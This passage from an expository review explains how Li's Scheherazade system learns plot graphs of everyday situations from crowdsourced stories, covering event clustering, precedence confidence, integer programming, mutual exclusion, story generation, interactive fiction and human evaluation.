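Li's dissertation describes how such a round could work. Workers mark the sentences that don't belong in each group, and the program removes a sentence if enough workers agree. Workers then choose one sentence to summarize each group and use these summaries to move the removed sentences into groups where they fit. In a preliminary test on the bank robbery stories, this raised purity from 72.2 to 89.8 percent. Li describes that as close to the level at which people agree with one another, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

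The drawback is the cost, which grows with the complexity of the situation. Li and colleagues modelled the idea on work by Fatima Boujarwah and colleagues, who spent $110 on several rounds of crowdsourcing for a single script. That is more than the $36 to $80 that Li's team paid for the stories.

Wanzare and colleagues used far fewer human judgements. They worked with short lists of steps, some from Regneri and colleagues' collection. They started from the problem that some descriptions mean the same thing only in a particular situation. For example, "walk up the ramp" and "board plane" describe the same event when someone is taking a flight, but a general measure of word meaning is unlikely to show this. The researchers ran a clustering program several times with different settings and noted which descriptions kept changing groups. Workers on Mechanical Turk then matched these descriptions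 to steps in another person's list, and an answer counted only if three workers agreed.

The program then treated the matched steps as very close together, though it could still separate them, and moved their neighbours closer too. The researchers supplied only 3 percent of the links that a full comparison of all the lists would need. They measured the result with B-Cubed, which checks, for each description, how many of the others in its group belong with it and how many of those that belong with it are in the group. Word meaning alone scored 0.525, and adding position raised this to 0.531. With the workers' answers, it rose to 0.655. In a separate test, using 100 lists for each situation instead of 25 improved the score by less than 0.01, so a few judgements about difficult cases helped much more than collecting more lists.

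The examples for taking a shower show why position contributed so little. Using it moved "peel off dresses" from the group for getting dressed to the one for undressing. But it also put "place cloth in hanger" with undressing, because people hang up their clothes right after they undress. The human judgements for the matching took workers an average of 3.75 hours per situation across ten situations, compared with 2.78 hours for writing 25 lists.

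If people have grouped the steps for a situation, a program can learn from those groups and apply them to new texts. *Aligning Script Events with Narrative Texts* (2017) trains a system on hand-made groups from DeScript, then uses it to label the verbs in InScript stories with events. Verbs outside the script, such as "decide" in a story about baking a cake, get the label "non-script event", which serves the same purpose as Li's noise.

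### Embeddings and language models

Newer systems usually compare embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *CLUBench* (2026) compares embeddings from three models and finds that those from more advanced models consistently produce better groups of texts.

But similarity in meaning does not reliably show whether two sentences describe the same event. For *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) collected accounts of the Cinderella story and of a normal day from 1,100 people. The embeddings of "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a similarity of about 0.75, although the sentences belong to different parts of the story. The ballgown and the carriage made of food, which appear at almost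 the same moment, scored about 0.25. When the researchers grouped the embeddings with a density-based method related to OPTICS, the number and size of the groups changed markedly with the settings.

They therefore used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether descriptions matched. They had it list the main events of an average person's day ten times, then asked it whether each pair of items described the same event. They repeated each question three times, grouped the items by the average answer, and kept the events that appeared in at least seven of the ten lists. The result was 11 events, from waking up to falling asleep. This procedure keeps Li's assumption that important events recur, but the ten lists come from one model instead of ten people. The 1,100 participants did not influence which events made up the day, because the model only sorted their sentences into the events it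 had already produced.

Asking about every pair also takes a lot of computation, since the nearly 900 sentences in the pharmacy collection make roughly 375,000 pairs. In *LEDGER*, Wang and Zhou (2026) reduce the work by asking a language model to compare each text only with its nearest neighbours, as measured by embeddings. The model scores each pair from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no, and the system links the pairs that score high enough. If "walk up the ramp" matches "get on the plane", and that matches "board plane", the system can group all three without comparing the first and last directly. One bad link can also join separate events, so the system learns from the scores how far to follow such chains. On seven collections of short texts, it had the highest average accuracy of the six methods tested.

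Another advantage is that the user can tell the model in words what counts as the same. Wang and Zhou give the example of two customer requests about the same bank card, which share a topic but may differ in what the customer wants. A similar instruction could make the model group sentences about paying separately from sentences about not paying.

Grouping events in ordinary text remains much harder. *CLUE* (Maitra, Kwon and Li, 2026) combines each verb and its object with the full sentence, so that setting the table and setting a tennis record go into different groups. After clustering, GPT-4 Turbo names the groups, and the system merges those with similar names. F1 was 0.417 on one news collection, 0.260 on another and 0.320 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.240, 0.200 and 0.150 for the best earlier method. These scores depended on help, since the naming prompt included correct labels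 and the researchers set the number of groups from the true number of event types. The scores aren't comparable with Li's, because the texts cover many subjects instead of one situation. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

A language model can also skip the pairwise comparisons. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to read a whole batch of stories, list every distinct action, and give all paraphrases of an action one label. The model then describes each story using only those labels. The prompt also instructs it to separate events that share a sentence, which would make Li's rule of one verb per sentence unnecessary. But the model is allowed to include events that a story strongly implies without stating, so it can add steps that no worker mentioned, while every event in Li's method consists of sentences that workers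 wrote.

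## Working out the order of events

Once the sentences are in groups, Scheherazade works out which events come before others. Chambers and Jurafsky had trained their program on texts that use words to signal time. Li didn't need such signals because the workers' sentences were already in order.

For each pair of events, the program uses only the stories that mention both. If John orders before he pays, that story is one observation for "ordering comes before paying", and if he pays first, it is one for the opposite order. The program then accepts one of the two orders, or neither, as a precedence relation.

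### Why some events should stay unordered

A partial order is a set of rules that leaves some pairs of events without an order. Suppose a customer at a pharmacy hands over a prescription. The customer then takes out a wallet and the pharmacist counts the pills, in either order, and finally the customer pays. The plot graph has arrows from the prescription to the wallet and the pills, and from both of those to the payment, so it allows two legal sequences. If five events could happen in any order between the prescription and the payment, the graph would have seven events and allow 120 sequences. Li compares this with a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each arrow is a move from one event to the next. Such a diagram needs extra copies of the middle events to cover the same variations.

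The alternative is to assume one fixed order for everybody. Regneri and colleagues did so in effect when they used multiple sequence alignment, a method biologists use to compare DNA. It places the lists of steps side by side as columns and tries to put matching steps in the same row, with gaps where a list has no match. The program penalizes gaps and poor matches and looks for an arrangement with a low total penalty. This groups and orders the steps at the same time.

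But the program can't rearrange a list to make it fit. In an example from Wanzare and colleagues, people baking a cake can preheat the oven before or after mixing the ingredients. If two lists differ on this and the program puts mixing in one row, preheating has to appear in two rows, one above the mixing and one below. The graph that Regneri and colleagues built from the rows can branch where some people leave steps out, but the rows have a single order. They acknowledged that their system couldn't discover or record when steps can happen in either order, such as taking out a pan and taking out a bowl. Of their ten test situations, the system ordered the steps of cooking scrambled eggs least accurately, with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.85 for paying by credit card.

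Wanzare and colleagues first grouped the steps into events, then counted how many lists put one event before another. Their program draws an arrow from one event to another if more lists have them in that order than in the reverse. It then adds the arrows that follow from these, so if A precedes B and B precedes C, A precedes C. Two events with equal counts and no arrow between them can come in either order. In the graph for taking a shower, people undress and turn on the water in either order, and they wash their hair, wash their body and shave in any order. Less plausibly, they turn off the water before getting in. Requiring an exact tie to leave two events unordered is also strict, since a majority of 13 lists to 12 is enough for an arrow.

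### How sure to be of an order

Li asks for stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose *n* stories mention both events and *k* of them put A first. The confidence that A comes before B is:

confidence = [C(*n*, 1) + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *k* − 1)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* stories out of *n*. This is a one-tailed test based on the binomial distribution. It imagines that each writer chose the order by tossing a coin, and calculates how often fewer than *k* of the *n* tosses would come up heads. If that would nearly always be the case, *k* is too high for a coin to be a good explanation. (Strictly, the sum should also include the case of no heads at all, but this makes a difference only when there are very few stories.)

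In an invented set of pharmacy stories, 12 mention both handing over the prescription and paying, and 11 of those put the prescription first. The sum from C(12, 1) to C(12, 10) is 4,082, and dividing it by 2¹², or 4,096, gives a confidence of about 0.997. Another 12 stories mention both paying and the pharmacist explaining how to take the drug, and seven of those put the explanation first. The sum for this pair is 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 + 792 + 924 = 2,509, which gives a confidence of about 0.61.

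The program accepts a relation if its confidence is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it accepts the arrow from the prescription to the payment but leaves the explanation and the payment unordered. At 0.5, it also accepts the arrow from the explanation to the payment, so the five stories in which the customer paid before hearing the explanation no longer fit the graph.

Li and colleagues' *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* prints the sum with one more term than the dissertation does, up to C(*n*, *k*). A tie of six stories to six would then score 0.61 in both directions, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept two contradictory arrows. With the dissertation's formula, a tie scores 0.39 and neither arrow is accepted.

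The confidence depends on the number of stories as well as the share that agree. Three stories out of four give 0.63, nine out of 12 give 0.93, and 30 out of 40 give 0.999. This helps keep chance patterns in small samples out of the graph. With enough stories, however, even a mild preference becomes a fixed rule, because the test can show only that one order is more common, not by how much. If 60 stories mentioned both the explanation and the payment, and 35 put the explanation first, the share would be the same as seven out of 12. The confidence would be about 0.88, so the arrow would pass the 0.7 threshold even though 25 people wrote the opposite order.

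In the first version of the method, described in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li and colleagues set separate thresholds for the share of stories that put A first, *k*/*n*, and for the amount of evidence. To measure the evidence, they imagined *s* more stories whose order was unknown. If all of these put A first, the share would rise to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), and if none did, it would fall to *k*/(*n* + *s*). The confidence was 1 minus the gap between these two shares, or 1 − *s*/(*n* + *s*). Under this rule, 35 stories out of 60 would still give a share of only 0.58, however high the confidence.

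All these versions can leave two events unordered. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) explains that the program accepts neither order if both are equally likely or if there are too few data to decide. The finished graph looks the same in both cases. Missing arrows are most common near the start and end of a script, because workers begin and end their stories at different points. One may start with the drive to the cinema and another at the ticket counter, so fewer stories mention any given pair of early events.

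### Setting a high threshold and restoring arrows

Li found it hard to choose one threshold for a whole graph, because a value that works for one part may remove good arrows from another. One of the two methods in the dissertation starts with a fairly high threshold, around 0.7, which leaves out many arrows, and then restores some of them. It chooses which to restore by comparing distances in the graph with distances in the stories.

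The graph distance from event *a* to event *b* is the number of arrows on the shortest path between them. It is zero if the two are unordered and negative if *b* comes before *a*. The normative distance is how many sentences later *b* comes than *a*, averaged over the stories that mention both. The mean squared graph error measures how far apart these distances are:

mean squared graph error = average of (graph distance − normative distance)²

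The average covers every pair in which the graph puts *b* after *a* or leaves them unordered. An unordered pair counts twice, once in each direction.

Suppose the pharmacy graph has arrows from handing over the prescription to filling it and to paying. Only two stories mention both the filling and the payment. Both put the filling first, but two stories give a confidence of just 0.5, so the program has rejected that arrow. With invented averages, the distances before and after restoring it are:

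| From | To | Distance in stories | Distance in graph, before | Distance in graph, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Filling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prescription | Payment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Filling | Payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payment | Filling | −1 | 0 | Not counted |

Before the change, three of the four distances are wrong by one, so the error is 3/4. The restored arrow makes the direct arrow from the prescription to the payment redundant. Without the direct arrow, the path to the payment has two steps and the error falls to zero.

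The program starts with the pairs of events whose graph distance falls furthest short of the average in the stories. For each pair, it looks for an event that could come just before the second one and correct the distance. It adds an arrow from that event to the second one if this lowers the error of the whole graph and doesn't create a cycle. An arrow too weak to pass the general threshold can therefore still be added if the distances support it. Li also tried a more aggressive version, which adds every such arrow that doesn't create a cycle, even if the error rises. In some situations this matched human intuition better, so the error is only a rough guide to the quality of a graph.

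The two 2012 versions give very different impressions of how much the repairs help:

| Version | Situation | Average error before | Average error after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fast-food restaurant | 4.05 | 2.31 | 42% |
| First | Movie date | 6.32 | 2.99 | 47% |
| Second | Fast-food restaurant | 2.56 | 2.09 | 21.0% |
| Second | Movie date | 4.03 | 3.77 | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues averaged the first results over 128 combinations of settings and the second over 32. By the second version, they had changed the test for accepting an arrow and collected more movie stories. The graphs also had smaller errors before repair, which left less to fix. The repairs still lowered the average error in all four cases, but this is expected because the procedure was designed to lower it. After repair, the movie graph had a larger error in the second version than in the first.

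The error can't always fall to zero without making the graph more rigid than the stories support. At a fast-food restaurant, people may choose from the menu before or while they wait in line, and stories differ on which comes first. The graph correctly leaves the two events unordered, but the length of any path that crosses them will then differ from the average distance in the stories.

### Keeping as much as possible without cycles

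A plot graph must not contain a cycle, because every event in a cycle would have to come after another event in it, so none could happen. Any threshold of at least 0.5 prevents cycles of two events, since two opposite orders can't both score above 0.5, but it doesn't prevent longer cycles.

For example, suppose customers at an invented pharmacy show an insurance card, pay and sign a form. Five stories have them in that order. Four have paying, signing and showing the card, and three have signing, showing the card and paying. Each story is possible, but the majorities contradict one another:

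| Order | Stories in favour, of 12 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Card before payment | 8 | 0.81 |
| Payment before signature | 9 | 0.93 |
| Signature before card | 7 | 0.61 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all three arrows pass and form a cycle. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would break the cycle by removing the weakest arrow, but would also remove every other arrow below 0.7, including many that belong to no cycle. If each of the three orders appeared in four stories, all three arrows would have a confidence of 0.81, and the cycle would remain even at the higher threshold. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li and colleagues removed the weakest arrow from each simple cycle but had no general solution for cycles that share arrows.

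Li's second method in the dissertation considers the whole graph at once. It uses integer programming, which searches for the whole numbers that give the highest score without breaking a set of constraints. Each possible arrow from *a* to *b* has a variable *x*, which is 1 if the program accepts the arrow and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximizes the sum of

*x* × (log confidence − log threshold)

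over all possible arrows. An arrow above the threshold adds to the score, and a stronger one adds more. An arrow below the threshold would reduce the score, so the program leaves it out. Li usually sets the threshold at 0.5.

To prevent cycles, each event also has a level, which can be any positive whole number. For every possible arrow, the levels must satisfy:

level of *b* − *x* × level of *a* ≥ 1

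If the program accepts the arrow, *x* is 1 and *b* must have a higher level than *a*. If it rejects the arrow, *x* is 0 and the constraint requires only that the level of *b* is at least 1, which is always true. In the pharmacy example, accepting all three arrows would put payment at a higher level than the card, the signature higher than payment, and the card higher than the signature. No numbers can satisfy this, so the program has to reject an arrow.

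With natural logarithms, the three arrows score 0.48, 0.62 and 0.20. Dropping the weakest leaves a total of 1.10, more than dropping either of the others, so the program puts the card first, then the payment, then the signature. Where several cycles share an arrow, the program can compare dropping that one arrow with dropping several others.

Large problems of this type can take impractically long to solve, but scripts are small. Even a script with 60 events needs only 60 levels and 3,600 arrow variables. A commercial solver on an ordinary computer of the time took less than a second for each of Li's nine situations.

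### Variety and safety

Li describes the choice between the two methods as a familiar trade-off in machine learning. The high threshold leaves more events unordered, which allows more varied stories, though some may not make sense. It also shows the main structure more clearly. Integer programming keeps more arrows, so its stories are safer but more rigid.

The two methods produced different graphs for the movie date. Integer programming put parking the car in the right place and kept the enjoyment of the film between its beginning and end, while the threshold method did neither. But the threshold method allowed the couple to drink their sodas at any time and put their arms around each other during most of the film, which integer programming restricted too narrowly. Neither method was consistently too strict or too loose, since the threshold method allowed talking only after the couple had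 stood up to leave, while integer programming allowed it during most of the film.

Li thought integer programming worked better for the movie date, and the people who later checked the two graphs agreed with its graph slightly more often. But a movie date is a favourable case because most dates follow much the same course. Integer programming is also a sensible choice when there are few stories and each piece of evidence matters. With many stories, it may keep wrong arrows whose confidence is just above 0.5, and Li suggests raising the threshold. That would remove the weakest arrows, but not those whose confidence is high only because the collection is large.

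The choice also affects which events the graph contains. The threshold method leaves out any event that has no accepted order with any other, so the movie graph it produced has fewer events. Rare events often disappear for this reason. Sally slapping John isn't in the 2012 movie graph because too few people wrote about it for the program to determine when it happens.

Even a graph with many arrows allows far more stories than people wrote. From 60 bank robbery stories and a threshold of 0.6, Li and colleagues obtained a graph that allows at least 149,148 different sequences of events, and the bank robbery graph in the dissertation allows over a million. Li and colleagues agreed with all the arrows in the smaller graph but thought some were missing where events appeared in too few stories. Each missing arrow allows sequences that may make no sense.

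### What the order of sentences leaves out

A story has to describe events one at a time, even when they happen at once. In the stories about an extramarital affair, John and Amy are lying in bed when John's wife, Sally, opens the door, and workers may mention these overlapping events in either order. In the stories about a fast-food restaurant, John pays and the cashier hands over the food at separate times, but which comes first varies between stories. The plot graph treats both pairs of events as unordered, and Li suggests that people would have to label the stories to distinguish the two cases.

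Repeated events are a problem because each event appears only once in the graph, which can't loop back to it. As with the lines at the cinema, the program may merge a wait before handing over a prescription with a wait afterwards. If the counts for the two orders then cancel out, the graph allows waiting at any time.

The hardest part is telling whether an earlier event causes a later one or just happens to precede it. At a fast-food restaurant, customers either wait in line or drive up to the drive-through window before they order. Li and colleagues note that either is sufficient for ordering, but neither is necessary. Yet when Scheherazade makes a story, it generally treats an arrow in the graph as meaning that the later event can't happen until the earlier one has. A customer would then have to both stand in line and drive up to the window, unless the graph also records these as alternatives.

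Li and colleagues offer a partial defence, based on the literary theorist Roland Barthes's observation that readers tend to assume later events in a story happen because of earlier ones. Storytellers also leave out events that don't affect the rest of the story. If the workers did the same, the arrows will often match real causes. This is plausible for stories about a bank robbery, where people mostly mention what matters to the plot, but less convincing for Li's stories about daily routines, because the instructions ask people to describe everything that happens, including steps that are merely customary.

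People also tend to leave out the most obvious causes. In preliminary experiments, workers describing a restaurant mentioned either finding a table or sitting down, but seldom both, because one follows so directly from the other. The program needs stories that mention both events to work out their order, so it has the least evidence when the order is most obvious. Li later used this pair in the instructions as an example of what not to omit, with limited success.

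Collecting more stories of the same kind wouldn't show which events cause which. A rooster that crows before every sunrise doesn't make the sun rise, and Li and colleagues say the way to find out is to slaughter the rooster and watch for the sunrise. They suggest asking workers what would have happened if an earlier event had not happened. For example, would the pharmacist have handed over the drug if John had no prescription? If a worker answered no, we would learn more than any arrow in the graph can show, but not whether the pharmacist would have been unable to hand over the drug, unused to doing so, or forbidden to.

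## Separating alternatives and running the finished script

With arrows alone, the script would have a fast-food customer both stand in line and drive up to the window. Many other situations also have alternatives, such as a restaurant customer eating in or taking the food away, or a bank robber escaping or being arrested. Each worker usually describes only one alternative, and the program has to keep the alternatives separate after it merges the stories.

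People drew earlier plot graphs by hand and sometimes labeled the arrows leading to an event with "or", meaning that any one of several preceding events was enough for it to happen. Li instead looks for pairs of events that don't belong in the same story and joins them with a mutual exclusion relation. This is more general because it can also separate events that are far apart, such as an early choice and an ending.

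### Finding events that exclude each other

It wouldn't work well to list the pairs that never share a story. Two rare events can miss each other by chance, and two real alternatives may meet in a few stories because a writer combined them or because a sentence ended up in the wrong group. Li therefore uses mutual information, which measures how much the presence or absence of one event helps to predict the presence or absence of another. A story can contain both events, only the first, only the second, or neither. For each combination, the program calculates:

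contribution = *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of stories with that combination, and *q* is the share expected if the two events were independent. The mutual information is the sum of the four contributions.

Suppose that in 60 invented stories about a bank robbery, John pulls out a gun in 30, hands over a note in 25, and does both in five. If the gun and the note were unrelated, half of the 25 stories with a note would also have a gun. With natural logarithms, the contributions are:

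| Combination | Stories | Expected if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun and note | 5 | 12.5 | −0.0764 |
| Gun only | 25 | 17.5 | 0.1486 |
| Note only | 20 | 12.5 | 0.1567 |
| Neither | 10 | 17.5 | −0.0933 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 0.1356 |

The total of about 0.136 is well above 0.05, the threshold that Li used for the bank robbery. But mutual information is also high for events that go together, such as handing over a note and reading it, so the program also checks that the "gun only" and "note only" rows add up to more than zero. Here they add up to about 0.305, so the program draws a dashed line between the gun and the note, which rules out combining them even though five of the 60 writers did.

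A robber can use a note and also carry a gun. The test measures only how strongly people tend to keep two events apart in their stories, but the graph turns this tendency into a ban, so it can forbid a combination that five people wrote. The test also misses alternatives that few people mention. If two equally common events never appear together in 60 stories, each has to appear in at least 12 of them before the mutual information exceeds 0.05. Below that, the graph can allow the combination even though nobody wrote it.

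For the movie date, Li judged the exclusions in the graph correct but found some missing. One exclusion is between John meeting Sally at the theater and the couple going home. According to Li, stories in which the two meet at the theater usually end with them saying goodbye there, whereas writers who have John pick Sally up tend to describe the trip home. In *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues suggest the reason is practical, since Sally would have come in her own car. The counts fit both explanations equally well, and Guzdial and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no direct understanding of actions or their effects.

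### Events that both precede and exclude others

Exclusions can contradict the arrows. In the bank robbery graph, John covers his face near the start, and Sally, the teller, greets him after he has walked up to her. Tellers seldom greet masked men, so the two events exclude each other. They are also ordered, because a chain of arrows can link two events even if few stories mention both. No legal story could then contain the greeting, because the arrows rule it out before John covers his face and the exclusion rules it out afterwards.

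Li removes the contradiction by making the earlier event optional and the later one conditional. John may skip covering his face without blocking anything that follows, and Sally can greet him only if he hasn't covered it.

The program doesn't change the events if the later one can already happen by another route. Suppose restaurant customers order their food either to go or to eat in, and a waiter clears the table at the end. Ordering to go comes before clearing the table and excludes it. But customers can order to eat in instead, which leads to clearing the table, so the program doesn't need to make ordering to go optional. The program also has to check that this other route doesn't pass through two events that exclude each other.

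"Optional" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An event isn't optional just because many storytellers leave it out. Only six of Li's 60 bank robbery stories mention waiting in line, but a generated story could not leave it out for that reason alone.

Conditional events can be even stricter. Li and colleagues at first made both events in such a pair optional. Under the later rules, events that depend on a conditional event have to wait for it as long as it is still possible. If the robber leaves his face bare, Sally would then have to greet him before the robbery could go any further along that route, even though greeting a customer is only ordinary politeness.

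### What can happen next

To produce a legal sequence, the program adds one event at a time and updates the graph after each. Li's rules come down to these:

- An event can happen if every event with an arrow leading directly to it has happened, is optional, or is no longer in the graph.
- When an event happens, the program removes all the events it excludes. It then removes any event that has lost every event leading to it, and continues until there are no more to remove.
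- An event that has lost only some of the events leading to it stays in the graph. The program gives it new arrows from whatever came before the missing events, to preserve the rest of the order.
- When the program removes an optional or conditional event, the events after it stay.
- A skipped optional event expires as soon as an event directly after it happens, because going back to it would break the order.
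- The story ends when it reaches an event with no arrows leading out of it, or when nothing more can happen.

Removing events in a chain makes up for some exclusions the test missed. If John can no longer hand over a note, Sally can't read one, even if no dashed line connects the gun and the reading.

Li and colleagues illustrate these rules with their 2012 bank robbery graph, which has 31 events. At one point in their example, John has entered the bank, seen Sally, waited in line and approached her. Five events can happen next: John gives Sally a bag, John pulls out a gun, John hands Sally a note, Sally greets John, or Sally is scared. The gun and the note come after the greeting in the graph, but they can already happen at this point because the greeting is optional in this version.

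If John pulls out the gun, the note event is removed, along with several events that depend on it. The removal stops at events that can still follow from the gun, such as Sally collecting the money. The greeting also expires, and Li and colleagues remark that nobody would expect one at this point. After John has pointed the gun and Sally has screamed, he can give her the bag or demand money, or she can be scared. If he demands money, it can then be either collected in a bag or taken directly, but not both.

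The trace also shows some weaknesses. Sally can be scared as soon as John walks up, before he has produced a gun or a note. Li and colleagues think that some exclusions are too strict, such as the one that prevents Sally from giving John the bag once he has demanded money. They also think an arrow is missing from showing the gun to giving Sally the bag. In one of their two sample stories, John gives her the bag before he shows the gun, but the order isn't absurd because she has already read his note.

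### How many robberies

The number of legal sequences depends heavily on the version of the graph. It was at least 149,148 in 2012 and over a million in the dissertation. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Purdy and Riedl (2016) report more than 30 million for a version with 34 events, and 127,116 after they removed six events to make the graph manageable. Their graph for a fast-food restaurant has 19 events and allows 21,016 sequences.

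These totals must be far higher than the number of robberies a reader would recognize as different. Each small step that can happen at several points multiplies the total, so many of the sequences probably differ only in details such as whether Sally is scared before or after she gets the bag.

### Writing new stories

The simplest use of a finished graph is to generate stories. The program picks at random among the events that can happen next until the story ends. It can also generate many sequences and keep the one that scores best on some measure, such as novelty. In Li's tests, the generated bank robbery stories averaged 23 events, while those that people wrote had about 13 sentences. The graph combines steps that different workers mentioned, so generated stories tend to include details that most people would leave out.

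Li therefore separates what happens in a story from what the narrator mentions. The program ranks events by how typical they are of the situation and uses the ranking to choose which ones to tell. It then describes each chosen event with a sentence a worker wrote, and can favour sentences with more detail or a more positive or negative tone. However, an event that is typical of many situations does little to help the reader identify this one. Li also concedes that the stories lack surprises, as expected from a system that learns the usual course of events.

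### Playing the script

Guzdial and colleagues turned the graphs into text games with a system called Scheherazade-IF, where IF stands for interactive fiction. The player plays one character, and the system identifies who performs each event from the subjects of the sentences describing it. Anyone who is the subject often enough becomes a character, so the police are in the bank robbery game even though Li's cast had only John and Sally.

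At each turn, the system finds all the events that can happen next. If they all belong to the player, it shows them as a numbered list and waits. If they all belong to other characters, it picks one at random. If there are some of each, the player has five seconds to choose before another character acts. The time limit matters most near the end of the robbery, where the police arrive if the player hesitates too long, and the player can no longer escape. After every event, the system removes the events that are no longer possible and makes a new list.

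The choice of character makes a big difference. Sally has many events in the bank robbery, but Guzdial and colleagues found that hers are mostly reactions, while John's move the story forward. This is probably because people tell such stories with the robber as the main character. A real bank teller also makes decisions, but those decisions appear in the game only if enough workers wrote about them.

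Errors that a reader might overlook in a generated story can be awkward in a game. In the movie date, a player may meet Sally at the theater and then have to drive to her house to continue, because the early part of the graph comes from few stories. In the bank robbery, the player may be able to open the bank's door after entering. The workers' sentences were also too plain for a game and weren't addressed to "you", so the researchers wrote a new description for each event by hand.

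### Filling the gaps in a story

A plot graph can also do what SAM did with its hand-written scripts, which is to work out what a story leaves unsaid. Li gives the example of a man who covers his face, enters a bank and later runs away. Did he demand money? The program answers with a probability:

probability = legal sequences with the known events and the event in question / legal sequences with the known events

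In the small pharmacy graph with five events, two of the three legal sequences include paying in cash, one with change and one without, and the third includes paying by card. If a story mentions only that the pharmacist delivered the drugs and the customer left, the program therefore puts the probability of a cash payment at 67 percent. The estimate would be the same for a pharmacy where nine in ten customers pay by card.

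Li admits that legal sequences may not all be equally likely, and suggests giving each one a weight. But the weights are hard to learn from the workers' stories, because those stories also leave things out.

Counting the sequences is slow as well. Li proves that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a well-known hard puzzle into a plot graph. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition can be met in three ways, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". Li gives every variable two events that exclude each other, one for "true" and one for "false". Each condition is also an event, with arrows from the three events that would satisfy it, and it drops out if a story includes none of them. A legal sequence that includes all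 the conditions is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find out whether such a sequence exists would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The program can save time by first removing events that the known events rule out. If John handed over a note, it needn't consider any sequence in which he pulls out a gun. On random graphs with 10 to 16 events, this reduced the number of sequences by about 30 percent. It also introduced errors in up to 3 percent of the graphs, because removing an event can change which events must come before later ones.

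Purdy and Riedl estimate how likely events are without counting. They match the sentences of a story to events in the graph and look at what could have happened between each pair. An event that has to come before a known one is certain, unless it has an alternative. An event with no fixed order relative to the earlier of the two is very likely, since it fits in almost anywhere. Otherwise, an event is less likely the further it is from the earlier one. The program then discards everything that the known events exclude. Purdy and Riedl tested this by removing events from 2,000 generated stories and having the program estimate how likely each one was, on a four-level scale. It chose the same level as a full count about 74 percent of the time for the restaurant and 70 percent for the bank robbery, and took about 1 percent as long. The test compares the estimates only with the graph's own sequences,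 so it doesn't show how often people would agree with them.

Even a full count of the legal sequences can fail when a story departs from the script. If John pulls out a gun and also hands over a note, no legal sequence contains both events, so the probability of any other event is zero divided by zero. The count also gives a wrong answer when a customer leaves the pharmacy with the drugs without paying. Li's formula allows only events that happened as evidence, so a user can enter that the customer left with the drugs but not that the customer didn't pay. Every legal sequence with that ending includes a payment, so the program would give a probability of 1 that the customer had paid.

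## Testing whether a learned script is right

A plot graph can generate stories and answer questions even if many of its arrows are wrong. Researchers tested their graphs by asking people to judge the order of events, repair generated stories and look for mistakes in games.

People had improved the graphs by hand before most of this testing. Li built the movie date graphs from the gold standard groups, and Li and colleagues corrected the groups for their 2012 bank robbery graph. The later studies of games and inferences used the same stories and learning method, and neither gives separate results for uncorrected groups. None of the figures therefore shows how well the fully automatic system works. It would probably do worse, because errors in the groups carry over into the order of events.

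### Asking people what comes first

Li compared two graphs of the movie date, one made with a high threshold and repairs and the other with integer programming. From the threshold graph, Li drew 30 pairs of events joined directly by an arrow and 29 pairs with no order between them. Each of 144 Mechanical Turk workers judged seven pairs, saying which event was more likely to come first or that they couldn't tell. Two of the seven were planted pairs with an obvious order, and Li discarded all the answers of anyone who got either one wrong. The other five pairs per worker provided at most about 12 answers for each of the 59 pairs.

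Someone choosing at random among the three answers would match the graph 33 percent of the time. The workers' agreement with the graphs was:

| Pairs | Threshold, all pairs | Threshold, unanimous pairs | Integer programming, all pairs | Integer programming, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 76% | 57% | 88% |
| Ordered in the graph | 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Unordered in the graph | 28% | 20% | 34% | 33% |

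The figures for unanimous pairs are based on only 17 pairs, the 29 percent for which all the workers gave the same answer. The threshold graph had arrows for 12 of these, all in the right direction. It left the other five unordered, but the workers all chose the same order for four of them, so the graph was missing four arrows. Integer programming seems to have supplied two of the four, which would account for its whole lead on unanimous pairs. The threshold graph's overall score of 53 percent is slightly puzzling, because 70 percent of 30 pairs and 28 percent of 29 pairs come to 49 percent.

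The question that workers answered made agreement more likely for ordered pairs of events than for unordered pairs. An arrow means that every generated story has the two events in that order, but workers counted as agreeing with it even if they thought the order was only likely. If the graph leaves two events unordered, either order is allowed, but a worker who accepts both may still think one is more likely. In the invented pharmacy example, seven of 12 stories put the pharmacist's explanation before the payment. A worker who says the explanation is more likely to come first and a graph that allows both orders would both be correct, but the test would count this as a disagreement. Li acknowledges that the question's wording may have lowered the scores for unordered pairs.

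This makes disagreement among the workers informative. Li measured it by the entropy of the answers to each pair:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of workers who gave each of the three answers. The entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and about 1.10 if the answers are evenly divided. Suppose six workers say that a couple at the cinema kiss before they finish the popcorn, and six say the opposite. The entropy is then 0.69, and no answer can match more than half of the workers. But we would expect this split if couples do these things in either order, so it supports a graph that leaves them unordered.

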